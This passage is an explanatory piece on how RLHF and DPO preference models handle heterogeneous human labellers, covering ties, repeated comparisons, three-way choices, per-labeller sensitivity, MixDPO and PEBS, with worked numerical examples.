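The forced choices of different people look identical in all three rows. A tie button shows how many people see no difference. Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from noise, because people with stable but opposing views disagree with each other more often than with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both a tie button and repeated questions to measure net preference, lasting disagreement and the share of ties, the three quantities in their model.

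Even both together wouldn't reveal that Ben leans towards y, but a comparison with a third response might. If Ben prefers y to z but calls x and z a tie, his trace ranks y above x. The developer can infer this only if the dataset records which labels are Ben's.

Asking people to choose among three responses is another way to detect a mixed population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the users have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, as it would if all users were indifferent. Suppose half the users give long, medium and short answers utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse them. If each user picks a favourite according to the three-way version of Bradley–Terry, 44% pick the long answer, 12% the medium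 one and 44% the short one, whereas indifferent users would pick each a third of the time. The paper shows that one such choice per user can identify the whole distribution of tastes, given enough users, sufficiently varied responses and rewards that are linear in known features.

Developers may also want to know which response gives people the highest average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to many people produces the utility function of a "mythical user", who may represent the real users poorly. They assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a sensitivity β. If β is 10 and each user makes one comparison, every training method has some populations in which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average utility.

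The response that wins more often can even be worse on average. Suppose 60% of users prefer x by 2 and 40% prefer y by 4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Then x wins 54% of comparisons, although y is better by 0.4 on average. The logistic curve flattens at large differences, so the second group's stronger preference adds little to y's win rate.

Repeating the comparison with the same person helps. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) propose several estimators. One estimates the gap from W wins in d comparisons as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. In the example, this estimate favours x on average with up to 11 comparisons per person and y with 12 or more. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically as the difference in average utility shrinks. But an early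 Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user.

Both papers also assume that everyone has the same β. If Ana's utilities were twice as large and her β half as large, her choices would be the same. Labels therefore can't determine average utility unless the developer assumes that a given amount of noise represents the same amount of value for everyone. Edgeworth made the same assumption about the noticeable difference.

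### A sensitivity for each labeller

Sensitivity is easier to measure if everyone shares the same scores. With the threshold rule, the developer can look for one score per response and one threshold per labeller. All the conditions are linear in these unknowns, so linear programming can find a solution or show that none exists. Ana's and Ben's rankings of the prose and bulleted answers would have no solution, because no shared scores allow one person to prefer a to c and another to prefer c to a.

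*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a noisy version, in which labeller k prefers x to y with probability σ(αₖ(r(x) − r(y))). With a score gap of 1, a labeller with α = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with α = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A labeller with a negative α picks the worse response more often than the better one. Sensitive labellers again have more influence, this time because their labels are better evidence about the scores that all labellers share.

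This reasoning fails if people really disagree. Suppose most labellers rank the four answers as Ana does, and Ben agrees with them on two of the six pairs. The model would probably give Ben a negative α, and would then treat his label a ≻ b as evidence that b is better, although everyone agrees that a is better.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, allow sensitivity to vary without estimating it for each person. Ordinary DPO uses one β for every comparison. MixDPO draws β from a distribution that it learns during training, and minimises

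loss = −log E[σ(βΔ)],

where Δ is the winner's lead in reward and E is the average over β. A label that contradicts the model has less effect than in ordinary DPO, because it may come from a comparison with low sensitivity. Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points with the language model Pythia-2.8B. They find the largest improvements on datasets with more varied preferences.

MixDPO doesn't solve the problem of conflicting rankings. Every β in its distribution is positive, so the average win probability still rises with the score gap. Like any model with this property, MixDPO can't fit the 2+2 pattern that Ana and Ben produce.

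*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses individual labellers' identities, but for ratings from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. It fits a slope and an offset for each rater on top of a shared reward model, so that one person's 60 can correspond to another's 80. Most people supply few ratings, so the method pulls each person's values towards the population average, more strongly when the evidence is weak. For 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points, while accuracy at picking the preferred response stayed at 68.3%. A positive slope and an offset rescale a person's ratings without changing the order of the responses.
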